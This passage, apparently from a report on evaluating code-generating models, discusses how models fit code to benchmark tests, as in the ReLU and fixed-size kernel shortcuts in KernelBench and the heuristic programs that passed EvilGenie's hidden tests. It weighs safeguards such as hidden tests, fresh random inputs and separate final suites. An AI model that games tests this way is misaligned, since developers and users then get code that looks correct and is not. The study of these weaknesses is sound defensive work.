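The same argument could excuse the ReLU shortcut, since the prompt shows only positive inputs, but it is much weaker there. Many people need a kernel for one size, while nobody needs a ReLU function that accepts only positive numbers. A benchmark can settle both cases by specifying which sizes and values a kernel must handle. A fixed-size kernel should also check the input size and report an error if it doesn't match, so that later users don't get a wrong answer without warning.

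#### Withholding the sizes and values

Zhang and colleagues considered four kernels to be hacks. For these, they removed the exact input sizes and the code that generates the inputs from the prompt, but kept general descriptions of each input, such as "batch size by sequence length". The models then wrote new kernels, none of which repeated the earlier shortcuts.

This is weak evidence that the remedy works in general. It covers only four problems, and a new attempt might have avoided the same fault even with the old prompt. KernelBench is public, so a model may have memorized the sizes in training. Withholding sizes also prevents legitimate optimization for them, which matters in a benchmark that scores speed. A compromise would be to state the sizes but withhold the values.

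### Safeguards and their limits

#### Hidden tests

Hidden tests like CodeAssay's stop a model from copying the expected outputs, but they still have to differ from the visible ones in ways that catch programs that don't solve the task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting code fitted to tests, found several programs that used rules of thumb instead of solving the task and still passed the hidden tests. Failing hidden tests doesn't prove cheating either, since an ordinary bug can also cause a failure.

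Hidden tests also leak information as they are used. If a model is told which tests it failed, it can adjust its code to pass those cases without fixing the underlying fault. In reinforcement learning, tests influence the model even if it never sees them, because training gradually favors whatever code passes.

#### Fresh random inputs

A grader with a reference solution can generate new inputs for every grading run, as HPCAgent-Bench does with its second secret seed. A program that has memorized answers to old inputs then fails. But new inputs from the same generator leave the same kinds of cases untested. For example, the ReLU shortcut would pass any number of new inputs between 0 and 1.

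If the grader draws new inputs for each submission, a wrong program also gets another chance to pass each time someone resubmits it. A function that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing all 100 random tests. If someone submits it ten times and only the best result counts, it has a 99% chance of passing at least once. The grader should limit the number of submissions or count every result.

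#### A separate final suite

The most reliable way to grade code is with a test suite that was not used to select or train it. If Stroebl and colleagues had used HumanEval's original tests both to select programs and to grade them, every selected program would have passed, including the incorrect ones.

The final suite needs different kinds of inputs from the first suite, not just different examples of the same kind. In the earlier task, only a third of accepted programs are correct. If the final suite catches all the wrong programs, the measured share of correct programs is 33%, which is the true figure. If it shares some of the first suite's gaps and catches only half of the wrong programs, the measured share is 67%.

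A final suite only measures the result. If developers train ten versions of a model and release the one that scores highest on the final suite, they have also used it for selection. They then need another unused suite to estimate how good the released version is.
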